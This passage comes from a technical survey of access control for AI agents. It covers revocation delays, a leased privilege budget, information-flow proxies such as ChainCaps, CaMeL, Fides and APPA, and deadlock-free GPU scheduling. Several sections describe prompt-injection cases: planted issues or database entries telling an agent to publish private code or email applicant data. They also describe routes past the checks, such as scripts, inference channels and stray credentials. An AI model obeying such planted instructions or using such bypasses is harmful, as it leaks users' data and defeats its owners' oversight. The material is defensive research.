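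Ending every approval when its task ends would prevent such reuse, but users would face more prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing an approval with the facts that made it safe, such as the contents of the approved script, and asking the user again only if those facts change. Nobody yet knows which facts are enough for every kind of tool.

An approval can also go stale within a single task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a condition after the agent's first step:

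| Model | Unauthorised changes, no notice | With a notice | With a status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, followed the same pattern, but its provider refused many of the requests. Sending the agent a notice worked much better than giving it a tool to check for itself, which most models seldom used after the change. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the approval in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. This added less than a millisecond to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. If a different service holds the approval, it can issue a single-use reservation for that exact change, but the reservation, like a lease, can remain valid after a revocation until it expires.

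### Why revocation takes time

In OAuth, revocation takes effect immediately in principle. A late draft of the standard, edited by Lodderstedt, concedes that some servers may learn of it before others. The gap matters more when many gateways keep their own copies of an agent's permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
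2. It queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts to refuse the agent.
6. No further effects occur during a set period of observation.

A stored revocation is poor evidence that access has ended, so an administrator who sees a confirmation at stage 3 or 4 may wrongly believe that it has. Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. The share of calls let through depended on how the researchers divided them, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur. Short leases limit the damage, because a cut-off gateway can still read a token's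 expiry time.

An agent's work may continue even after its token is revoked everywhere. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the local process has exited. But the task has already queued a message, which a remote worker picks up and uses to complete a reservation. Scheduled jobs and credentials derived from the original token can also survive.

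The protocol first stops the issuer from creating any new access under the old grant. Each service then installs a barrier against actions that rely on that grant, and the controller accounts for every message still in transit between services. The grant is then classed as finished, still active or unknown, and a timeout never counts as finished. In a suite of 17 simulated scenarios, neither cancellation alone nor stopping new access without the barriers blocked a scheduled action, but adding the barriers did.

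Revocation can also remove too much access. Suppose an organisation gives access to one agent, which passes it on to a second. If the organisation revokes the first agent's access, the second should lose access too, unless the organisation also gave it to the second agent directly. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that a list of current permissions isn't enough to tell these cases apart. For ten agents and one permission, at least 2⁴⁵ different sets of grants can produce the same list today but require different decisions after some later revocation. Recording the difference takes only 45 bits, but the system has to keep track of who granted what.

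An agent's own notes are a poor place to keep that record. Choi and colleagues gave four open models pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. Each model got at most 2 of 16 pairs right when it worked from short extracts of the history. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, each got 15 or 16 right.

### What revocation cannot undo

Even an instant revocation acts only on the future. Zhou and Zhang point out that its effect depends on how far an operation has progressed:

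| When the revocation arrives | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent has acted | The operation | Nothing |
| After the agent has read data | Further reads | Copies in its context, memory and files |
| After it has submitted a request | New requests | The submitted one, unless the service cancels it |
| After it has delivered a message | Further messages | The recipient's copy |

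In the release task, ending repository access after an hour stops the agent from fetching new code, but the code it has already fetched is still on the test machines and partly in its context. If the agent has published a false release note, withdrawing its permission to publish won't stop customers from seeing the note.

Leases are therefore most useful against harm that grows with time, such as a hijacked agent working through one repository after another. They do little against harm that takes a second, so to prevent that, an access system has to record what the agent has already read and refuse the next permission on that basis.

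### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine leases with such a memory in a design they call elastic least privilege. An issuer, the program that creates the agent's credentials, enforces three limits. In the paper's running example, a coding assistant works for a user with one public repository and 48 private ones, who also contributes to somebody else's public repository:

| Limit | Meaning | In the example |
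|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Access the agent always has, at no cost | Reading issues in the two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can get unless its owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | What it may never hold, whatever it pays | Deletion, administrative changes, and the three Rule of Two properties together |

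Everything above the baseline is a lease, and the agent pays for it by the minute. Each permission has a weight w, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold a read permission for an hour and a write permission for 20 minutes. The cost rate is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum runs over all the permissions the agent holds above its baseline. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, s = 1/(1 − φ). With one of the three Rule of Two properties s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third outright. Because s applies to the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling also makes the others more expensive.

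The factor h penalises repeated requests, including refused ones. It starts at 1, and each earlier request adds 0.25, which halves every 30 minutes. A looping or hijacked agent that sends a burst of requests soon faces high prices.

The agent draws on a budget that holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes at the new rate of use. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every permission above the baseline. A request that the budget can't cover goes to the owner, who can approve extra units for that purpose alone.

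The budget limits the total access an agent can hold over time. If e is the combined weight of the permissions it holds above the baseline, then between times t₀ and t₁

∫ e dt ≤ b₀ + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ

where b₀ is the budget at the start, r the refill rate and Δ any units the owner added. This holds because the agent pays at least e units a minute (s and h are never below 1) and can't spend more than it had at the start plus what came in. With a full budget and no additions, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, which is equivalent to five write permissions held throughout. In a session that has both read strangers' text and opened private data, every price triples, so the limit falls to 300, or five read permissions. Delays in revocation can push the total slightly higher.

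The properties that determine s belong to the session. As under the Rule of Two, they outlast the lease that introduced them, because what the agent has read stays in its context until the system discards it and the session ends. The issuer starts a new session only when the owner sets a new task, and helper agents inherit the properties, so an agent can't clear them by restarting or delegating. Tracking properties by session is a rough substitute for tracking the data itself. It counts a session as sensitive even if nothing private influenced the next action, and it doesn't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated agent.

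The issuer also shows the planner the cost of each option and the current cost of the planner's unused permissions, so the planner can choose a less powerful tool or return permissions it isn't using.

### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues simulated two tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in the public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing have a combined weight of 4, which is multiplied by 3 because writing to a public repository gives the session a second Rule of Two property, so together they use 12 units a minute.

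| Plan | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both permissions for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |
| Reading for 6 minutes, then both for 6 | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 |

The rate in the last step is 14 because the second request came soon after the first. Most of the saving comes from releasing permissions early. Holding both permissions for only 12 minutes would have used 144 units, so early release saves 96 units and postponing write access saves another 51. If the agent had asked in two steps but kept both permissions until the 20-minute write lease ran out, it would have used about 288 units, more than if it had asked for everything at the start.

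In the other task, the agent summarises public issues, one of which contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute and gets eight before the next would use too much of its budget. The issuer combines that request and the 21 that follow into a single question to the owner, who sees an agent asking for 22 private repositories to summarise some issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight. It tries to open a public pull request while it has access to the private repositories, and again after losing it. The ceiling blocks both attempts because the session has read strangers' text and private code.

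The ceiling therefore prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could reach and for how long. Even that limit works only if the attacker is slow. By the paper's formulas, an agent that copied each repository in six seconds, released its access and requested the next could read all 48 in five minutes, using about 100 units of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can take seconds. For permissions whose misuse can't be undone, they recommend applying the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

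If each action counted against a risk budget, such a burst of actions would use up the budget faster. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) count the loss from each action that would probably remain after attempts to repair it. In their simulation of purchasing agents, checks that approved each purchase separately let the group exceed its risk limit by a factor of 2.4 on average.

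The two coding tasks are illustrations, with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose to show how the design behaves. They have not tested the design with a real agent. The main uncertainty is whether planners would respond to the prices at all, since a planner could ignore them or save units by doing the task badly. They propose comparing agents given no information, an instruction to prefer less access, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget.

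### Objections to a privilege budget

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea of pricing access to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON proposed that intelligence staff spend tokens on access, with one token representing the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Researchers later proposed a market in such tokens. A design from 2012–13 gave users a budget for each period, charged more for powerful roles and put an infinite price on forbidden combinations.

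Under these schemes, people had to consider how much of their budget each step would use, and they might spend whatever was left before the period ended. An agent's planner can compare these amounts at every step without tiring, and a budget that refills continuously gives less reason to use up the remainder. But people also saved their budgets because overspending attracted auditors. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the issuer has to enforce the limit.

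Setting risk weights was another obstacle for the earlier schemes and remains one, because nobody can show that writing is exactly three times as risky as reading. Parkinson and colleagues reply that the order of the weights can follow rankings that platforms already use, such as GitHub's roles from Read to Admin, and that the ceiling and the bound hold for any positive weights. This is correct, but how useful the bound is depends on the weights. If they are too low, an attacker can do a great deal within the budget, and if they are too high, the agent keeps interrupting ordinary tasks to ask the owner.

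An attacker could also drain the budget on purpose. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as a loss of availability, not safety, and note that an empty budget is itself a warning. The loss could still be considerable, because in the example a drained budget takes two hours to refill and all of the owner's tasks for that agent draw on it.

Restricting permissions based on session history will also block some legitimate work. A developer may want an agent to read public issues, copy a function from a private repository and publish it in a public one, but the ceiling doesn't allow that combination. The owner can approve a single exception or split the work between sessions with a checked handover, as in the release task. A new session doesn't solve the problem if the work in it needs the same three properties.

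The most serious difficulty is access that bypasses the issuer. Its guarantees hold only if every credential the agent can use passes through it, which Parkinson and colleagues call their most demanding assumption. A tool server may keep an old token or have broad access of its own, and an agent may find a key in a configuration file. The issuer would then report that the agent was back at its baseline even though the agent could still change production systems. Parkinson and colleagues leave this problem open, so for now a team would have to find and remove such credentials before it could rely on the budget or the ceiling.

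## Restricting where data may go after access is granted

A rule that covers a whole session can block harmless actions. Once the release agent has read a stranger's bug report and the private repository, the ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose stops it from publishing anything, even a note with nothing private in it. The alternative is to grant the tools together and restrict which data may pass between them, which computer scientists call *information-flow control*. A program labels each piece of data, updates the label as tools copy or combine the data, and checks it before the data goes anywhere it could cause harm.

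### The salary summary

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of the four calls, but the email breaks company policy because it sends out salary data meant only for internal use. The paper calls this permission laundering, and it can happen without an attacker.

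Their system, ChainCaps, is a proxy between an agent and its MCP tool servers. It gives every value a set of permitted destinations. A destination is an operation with a scope, such as writing files in one folder or sending requests to one web service. The proxy works in three steps:

1. When data arrives from a source, it gets the set that an administrator chose for that source.
2. When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them permit. The tool's own description can narrow the set further.
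3. Before a call that has an outside effect, the proxy works out which values contributed to it. It allows the call only if every one of them permits the destination.

In the example, the summary inherits the spreadsheet's restriction:

| Value | Show to the user | Send by email |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No |
| Web benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | No |

The agent can therefore show the summary to its user but can't email it. In notation, if tool t turns the values x₁ to xₖ into y, then

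B(y) = P(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where B(x) is the set of destinations for x and P(t) is the widest set the tool may pass on.

A language model complicates this because the proxy can't determine which parts of the context influenced a particular sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one set of permitted destinations for the whole context and removes a destination as soon as the agent reads anything that doesn't permit it. After opening the salary spreadsheet, the agent couldn't send even an unrelated email, such as a lunch invitation.

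### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove a *non-amplification theorem*, which states that if the proxy allows a call without a special release, every source that contributed to the call permitted the call's destination from the start.

Each source starts with its own set of allowed destinations, and every later step only intersects sets, so no step can add a destination that one of its inputs lacked. The final value's set therefore lies inside the starting set of every contributing source. The proxy allows the call only if the destination is in that final set, so the destination must also be in all the starting sets. The salary data therefore can't be sent by email, however often the agent summarises, translates or reformats it.

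The theorem assumes that the tool descriptions are correct and that the proxy detects every movement of data. It does not cover whether the administrator chose sensible starting sets.

### How well it worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 with attacks and 26 without. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, attempted each task three times with the proxy and three times without it. Attacks succeeded 25–68% of the time without the proxy, depending on the model, and 0–4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96–100% of the benign tasks, and the proxy typically added about a tenth of a millisecond to each call. The researchers chose tasks in which combining tools was dangerous, so the 25–68% range doesn't show how often ordinary agents leak data.

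These results depended on careful descriptions of what each tool reads, sends and passes on. A separate test varied their quality:

| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive descriptions let most attacks through and also broke half of the legitimate work. An administrator therefore can't assume that a policy that blocks many tasks also stops attacks. The checklist recovered most of the protection, which is encouraging for teams without a specialist.

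The proxy also did worse on a set of hard benign cases, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Session isolation, which resets the context's set of destinations when a new task begins, reduced this to 20%. The reset is safe only if the agent's context is also cleared, because otherwise the salary figures would remain in it without their restriction.

### Keeping data out of the planner's context

Keeping restricted data away from the model that plans the work can prevent many of these false alarms. Two 2025 designs, CaMeL and Fides, do this in different ways.

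CaMeL uses two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the first receives only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to carry out the task. The second reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and its answers become values in the program. An instruction hidden in an email can alter a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies the policy at every tool call.

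*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, which keeps the usual loop in which a model, the planner, chooses its next step after each result. Fides labels each value with who may read it and whether it is trusted. When values are combined, only people who may read all of them may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted. If a tool's result would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but it may then lose the use of tools that require a trusted context.

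The difference between CaMeL and Fides matters when a user asks an agent to complete whatever is on a to-do list. CaMeL writes its program before anything reads the list, so the program has to cover every kind of item the list might contain. Fides can read the list and then plan, but it then has to work under a more restrictive label.

Agents finish fewer tasks under both designs. Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found no genuine successful attack when the policies were enforced. Averaged over the benchmark's four application areas, Fides finished 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent without protection and 42% for an ordinary agent under the same policies. Hiding data therefore recovered only part of the loss.

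Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair because, in practice, an agent without flow control asks its user before each consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, Fides 50.1%, and Prudentia 59.1%. Prudentia, which they developed, extends Fides by showing the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid violations. On this measure, flow control increases availability. The argument is convincing for users who would otherwise have to approve each consequential action, but less so for the many who have turned prompts off.

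How much CaMeL reduces an agent's success rate depends heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in systems of cooperating agents on industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had not switched on any data policies, so the drop came from the way CaMeL plans. Most failures occurred because an agent discovered a necessary step only after seeing a result, when the program could no longer be changed.

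Small models do much worse, because they struggle to write programs that run. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. The share of benign tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and token use more than tripled, from 28,000 to 93,700 per attempt. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Fides can cost more than CaMeL when an agent works through a screen. On 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model charges of $76.07 for Fides and $5.40 for CaMeL.

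In Jiang and colleagues' own comparison, ChainCaps blocked two to four times as many recorded attacks as a simplified model of Fides that gave each value a single sensitivity level. The real Fides tracks sets of permitted readers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is better.

### When restrictions accumulate

The theorem holds because restrictions only grow. For the same reason, an agent that works long enough may end up unable to send anything to anyone, which researchers call *label creep*.

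In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated groups of agents, without using language models, to study how far a better arrangement of agents can prevent restrictions from accumulating. An agent became restricted when it handled restricted data, even if it only passed the data on. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the share of tool calls affected by restrictions, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. Direct links between agents also helped, because a coordinator that relays every message soon collects every agent's restrictions. But each link is another channel to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the accumulation.

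A system therefore needs a way to continue after a restriction blocks it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that an agent can't unblock a release by reading more, because each new item either shrinks its set of permitted readers or leaves it unchanged. When their system, APPA, refuses a release, it lists the ways to proceed that the policy allows.

In one of their examples, an agent has to read a customer's ticket in an internal system and then file a public issue on GitHub. Reading the ticket would restrict the agent's audience to employees and so block the public issue. Depending on the policy, the agent may have several options:

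- *Use a temporary branch.* A copy of the agent reads the ticket and returns only a few fixed fields, such as the severity and the affected component. The system then discards the copy's context, and the main agent never sees the ticket.
- *Clean the data.* An approved program removes names and secrets, and the cleaned version gets a wider audience.
- *Ask for a ruling.* A person or program with the authority to do so approves one exact call. The approval doesn't carry over to the next one.
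- *Accept the restriction.* The agent reads the ticket itself and gives up the public issue.

APPA also has to catch tools that read and send data in a single operation, so it checks the label that the agent would have after the call. One tool in its tests fetches a confidential legal packet and emails it to a recipient. A check of the agent's current label would not flag this call, because the agent hasn't read the packet yet.

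Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks, and none of the 1,320 attempted attacks succeeded. On their own set of 20 office scenarios, agents with APPA completed 88–90% of tasks. Agents without its restrictions completed 90–92.5%, but attacks on them succeeded 30–39.5% of the time. On AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark, agents with APPA completed 64–77% of tasks, compared with 83–98% for unprotected agents, though the scoring differed slightly.

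Much of APPA's usefulness comes from its ways of recovering. With GPT-5.6 Luna, agents completed 88% of the office tasks under the full system, 56.5% without branches, and 35% when APPA refused calls without offering a remedy. Security was the same in all three. The office scenarios were designed to exercise these mechanisms, so other workloads may benefit less.

### Who may release restricted data

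Someone with the authority to do so must approve each of these exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish *declassification*, which releases restricted data, from *endorsement*, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. In the GitHub example, the fixed fields limit how much a hijacked branch can send, but the severity of a confidential ticket is still confidential, so the company has to decide whether that field may become public. The branch could also report a critical fault as minor, so the company has to decide separately whether to trust the answer.

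A model must not be able to decide where data may go just by giving a persuasive explanation. *SafeFlow* (2026) allows a model's explanation to serve as evidence of a risk but not to remove a label. ChainCaps requires a signed token that works only once, for one destination and one chain of data.

Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a document. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. For secrets, they ask the user about each call instead, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. A user who endorses an email without noticing an injection in it also approves the injection. Their experiments assume that people would catch such attacks, which is optimistic given approval fatigue.

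Zhou and Zhang add that a narrow answer format does not replace authority. The answer to "is this draft approved for external release?" is a single bit, but it can lead to a confidential document being sent outside the company. They also warn that permission to release data can become broader as it passes through the system. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail. The mail service will then accept a message to Bob, because it has not received the user's limits.

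### When a joint grant becomes acceptable

The combination check rejected the release task because private code could reach the public page. Flow control can remove that path, so a team could grant all four permissions in one session that the Rule of Two would not allow to run unsupervised. Three conditions have to hold:

- The public output doesn't depend on restricted data, or depends only on a part that somebody may release.
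- Every route out of the system passes through the checks.
- The labels and tool descriptions are correct.

For example, a temporary branch could read the private code and return a category from a fixed list for each fix. If the team has decided that these categories may be public, the main agent can use them in the note without seeing the code. This is more flexible than two separate sessions because, when a test fails, the main agent can send another branch to look at the code and still publish afterwards.

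That arrangement protects only the code. To guard against a false note, the agent should read strangers' bug reports in a branch too. If the team wants a paragraph that explains the code changes in detail, the whole note depends on restricted data, and flow control would block it until somebody released that exact text. That takes as much human review as the two-session design.

### What the checks cannot see

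Data can leave by a route that the checks don't cover. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps used hidden instructions, scripts or shell commands. An agent can write data into a script, and the script can send it out later without another visible tool call. In the release task, the GPU machines would still have to stay offline, because the proxy can't monitor the test code that runs there.

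An agent can also reveal a secret without copying it. If it emails Alice when a salary is above a threshold and Bob when it is below, anyone who sees the recipient learns something about the salary. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers direct copying but not this kind of inference, and they argue that ruling it out would block too much useful work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that refused requests can also leak information about the protected data if an outsider sees their contents. In the same example, seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless.

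Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to that address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0% with the separate channels.

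Finally, a permitted flow can carry bad content. Costa and colleagues note that an injected email could make an isolated model return an empty summary, which Fides would still deliver to the intended recipient. Flow control also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong job.

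## Sharing compute and limits among several agents

Any number of agents can read the same repository at once, but a GPU running one agent's tests can't run another's. An agent may therefore have every permission its task needs and still be unable to finish because other agents are using the machines. Agents that each stay within a budget or quota can also exceed it together.

### How two jobs block each other

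Suppose a team's cluster has 12 GPUs, and two agents each submit a job that needs eight of them for an hour. The cluster hands out GPUs one at a time, and each job ends up with six. Each keeps its six and waits for two more, so neither ever starts, although the cluster could have run either one immediately. Computer scientists call this a *deadlock*. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, a survey from 1971, listed four conditions behind it:

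- *Mutual exclusion*: only one job at a time can use each resource.
- *Hold and wait*: a job keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- *No preemption*: nobody can take a resource from a job before the job has finished with it.
- *Circular wait*: each job in a circle is waiting for something that the next one holds.

When resources are interchangeable, a circle of waiting jobs isn't always a deadlock. If the cluster had 14 GPUs and a third job was using two of them, that job would eventually finish, and one of the others could then take its two GPUs and start.

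Most permissions in the release task can't cause a deadlock, because several agents can hold them at once. For example, two agents can both read the repository while they wait for GPUs. Deadlocks come from exclusive resources, which may belong to different systems. One agent might lock the release branch and wait for the GPUs, while another holds the GPUs and waits for the branch.

### Preventing deadlock

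An allocator can prevent deadlock by making sure that one of the four conditions never holds. It can't remove mutual exclusion everywhere, because two agents can't safely edit the same file at the same time. That leaves these remedies:

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Request everything at once | Hold and wait | Resources may sit idle until the job needs them |
| Acquire resources in a fixed order | Circular wait | A job may have to take something long before it needs it |
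| Take resources back | No preemption | Interrupted work may be lost |
| Admit only requests that leave a safe state | None in advance, but the allocator never lets a circular wait become unavoidable | Every job has to declare its maximum beforehand |

If both jobs in the example have to request all eight GPUs at once, one gets them and the other waits with none. Requiring agents to request resources in a fixed order would prevent the deadlock over the release branch. If the branch comes before the GPUs, an agent that already holds GPUs can't request the branch. In the version Coffman and colleagues describe, a job may request only types of resource that come later in the order than those it holds. A job that needs eight GPUs therefore still has to request them all at once, because it couldn't request two more after getting six.

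Taking resources back works well when the system can save a job's state with little overhead and restore it later. Suppose a job on eight GPUs saves its progress every 15 minutes. An interruption at a random moment loses 7.5 minutes of work on average, or one GPU-hour across all eight.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the safe-state rule, usually called the banker's algorithm. Each job states the most it will ever need. Before granting a request, the allocator checks that all the jobs could still finish in some order, even if each asked for its maximum. In the example, let the two jobs hold a and b GPUs, so that 12 − a − b are free. The first job can reach its eight if

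8 − a ≤ 12 − a − b

which simplifies to b ≤ 4. By the same reasoning, the second can reach its eight if a ≤ 4. Whichever job finishes first returns its GPUs, and the other can then finish too. The state is therefore safe as long as at least one job holds four GPUs or fewer. If the first job has five and the second has four, the allocator refuses the second a fifth, even though three GPUs are free. With five each, two GPUs would still be free, but both jobs would need three more.

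This rule suits agents badly, because an agent often discovers what it needs as it goes and may declare a high maximum to be safe. If both agents declare 12 GPUs instead of eight, the condition b ≤ 4 becomes b ≤ 0, and the second job gets nothing until the first finishes. Course notes from the University of Virginia explain the algorithm, but their author doesn't know of any modern software that uses it. Programmers more often write code that can't deadlock, or they detect a deadlock, kill a job and restart it.

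Deadlock is simple to detect when one program can see what every job holds and has requested. The program looks for a job whose request fits in the free resources, assumes the job finishes and returns what it holds, and repeats the search until no remaining request fits. Any jobs left are deadlocked. If two jobs hold six GPUs each, with none free, and both request more, neither request fits, so both jobs are deadlocked.

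For agents, the resources often belong to separate services, such as a code host and a compute cluster, and no program can monitor all of them. According to the University of Virginia notes, only heuristics are available in that case. One is to limit how long a job waits. But if two jobs give up and retry at the same times, they can block each other again, a pattern called livelock. A random delay before each retry makes this less likely.

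### Waiting for eight GPUs or starting with four

All-or-nothing allocation solves the deadlock, but it leaves four GPUs idle while each job runs. If the second job can also run on four GPUs, it can start at once. Each job needs eight GPU-hours. With linear slowdown, meaning that half the GPUs take twice as long, the second job finishes in two hours on four GPUs. It would finish at the same time if it waited an hour for eight.

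The second job benefits from starting early only if it can use more GPUs later. In the first hour it does four GPU-hours of work. When the first job ends, the second can move to eight GPUs and do the remaining four GPU-hours in half an hour.

| Rule | First job finishes | Second job finishes | Eight GPUs free for a third job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six GPUs each | Never | Never | Never |
| All-or-nothing | 1 hour | 2 hours | After 2 hours |
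| Second job starts on four and stays there | 1 hour | 2 hours | After 1 hour |
| Second job starts on four and expands | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | After 1.5 hours |

The last column shows that when the second job starts on four GPUs and stays there, its own finishing time doesn't change, but a third job that needs eight GPUs can start an hour earlier. If the second job expands, the third job loses half of that hour.

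Slowdown is often worse than linear because the GPUs have to exchange data or each one runs short of memory. If four GPUs work at only 40% of the speed of eight, the second job takes 2.5 hours when it stays on four, and waiting would have been faster. If it can expand after an hour, it finishes in 1.6 hours, so starting early is still worthwhile. The release task can't start on fewer GPUs because its tests need all eight.

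### What Kubernetes schedulers do

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs on clusters of machines. Its scheduler chooses a machine for each *pod*, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs. Kubernetes' *PodGroup Scheduling* warns that the standard scheduler, which handles pods one after another, can deadlock two machine-learning jobs in the way described above, with each job getting some of its pods placed but not enough to start.

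*Gang scheduling* places a group of pods together or not at all. Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling* sets out the steps:

1. The scheduler waits until the group has at least a minimum number of pods, called `minCount`.
2. It looks for a machine for every pod in the group, without starting any.
3. If at least `minCount` pods fit, it starts those that fit. Otherwise it starts none, and other jobs can use the space while the group waits.

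If each pod in the example uses one GPU, a `minCount` of eight gives all-or-nothing allocation. A `minCount` of four lets the second job start with the four free GPUs. Its other four pods go back to the queue, and the scheduler can place them when the first job ends. The second job then finishes at 1.5 hours, provided its software can use GPUs added after it starts.

Kubernetes' *PodGroup Scheduling Policies* recommends gang scheduling for groups whose workers must all run at once, and a "basic" policy, which starts whichever workers fit, for other groups. Joint and separable needs for permissions differ in the same way.

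Gang scheduling is still new in Kubernetes itself. It reached beta in version 1.37, which Kubernetes (2026) described in September, and administrators have to switch it on. Version 1.37 also lets the software that manages a job change `minCount` after the job has started. Taking one GPU from a job that needs eight leaves the other seven useless, so a group can be configured to have all its pods evicted or none. In version 1.36, a single high-priority pod could still displace one member of such a group, a fault that version 1.37 fixes.

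The guarantee applies only when the group first starts, so a job can later fall below `minCount` if a machine fails. The scheduler also tries pods in a fixed order, so it may miss a workable arrangement when a group's pods have different requirements.

Many teams also use Kueue, an add-on that decides when each job in a queue may start. By default, it reserves the quota for a whole job at once. But Kueue's *All-or-nothing Scheduling* explains that a job can fit within the quota and still be unable to run, because the quota doesn't track where GPUs are free. Suppose eight GPUs are free, four on each of two machines. Kueue would admit a job whose single pod needs eight, and the pod would then wait indefinitely because it can't be split across machines. An option called topology-aware scheduling checks where the free GPUs are before admitting the job.

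Kueue's *Setup All-or-nothing with ready Pods* notes that two jobs may deadlock under the default settings if the quota doesn't match the hardware, even though both would finish if run one after the other. As a safeguard, Kueue can evict any job whose pods aren't all ready within a set time. It can also admit jobs one at a time, so that a job starts only when the previous one is fully running.

Kueue calls its version of partial allocation partial admission, and the feature is in beta. The user specifies how many pods a job should run at once and the minimum it can run with. In an example from Kueue's *Run A Kubernetes Job*, a job requests 20 pods at once, with a minimum of five. Only nine processors are free, so Kueue starts nine pods, and the job still completes all 20 pieces of work. Kueue reduces the number of pods only if it can't make room for the full request by borrowing quota or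 preempting other jobs. An agent that specifies a lower minimum may therefore still displace someone else's work.

According to Kueue's *Elastic Workloads*, a job marked as elastic can change its number of pods while it runs, but it can't yet use partial admission. To finish in 1.5 hours, the second agent would have to submit an elastic job with four pods and raise the number to eight when the first job ends. Kueue has to approve the increase, so another job could take the GPUs first.

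All-or-nothing allocation can also delay large jobs, and none of these features entirely prevents this. A job that needs eight GPUs can wait a very long time if small jobs keep taking GPUs as they come free. The scheduler can hold free GPUs idle until eight are available, or it can evict small jobs and lose some of their work.

### When agents have to coordinate themselves

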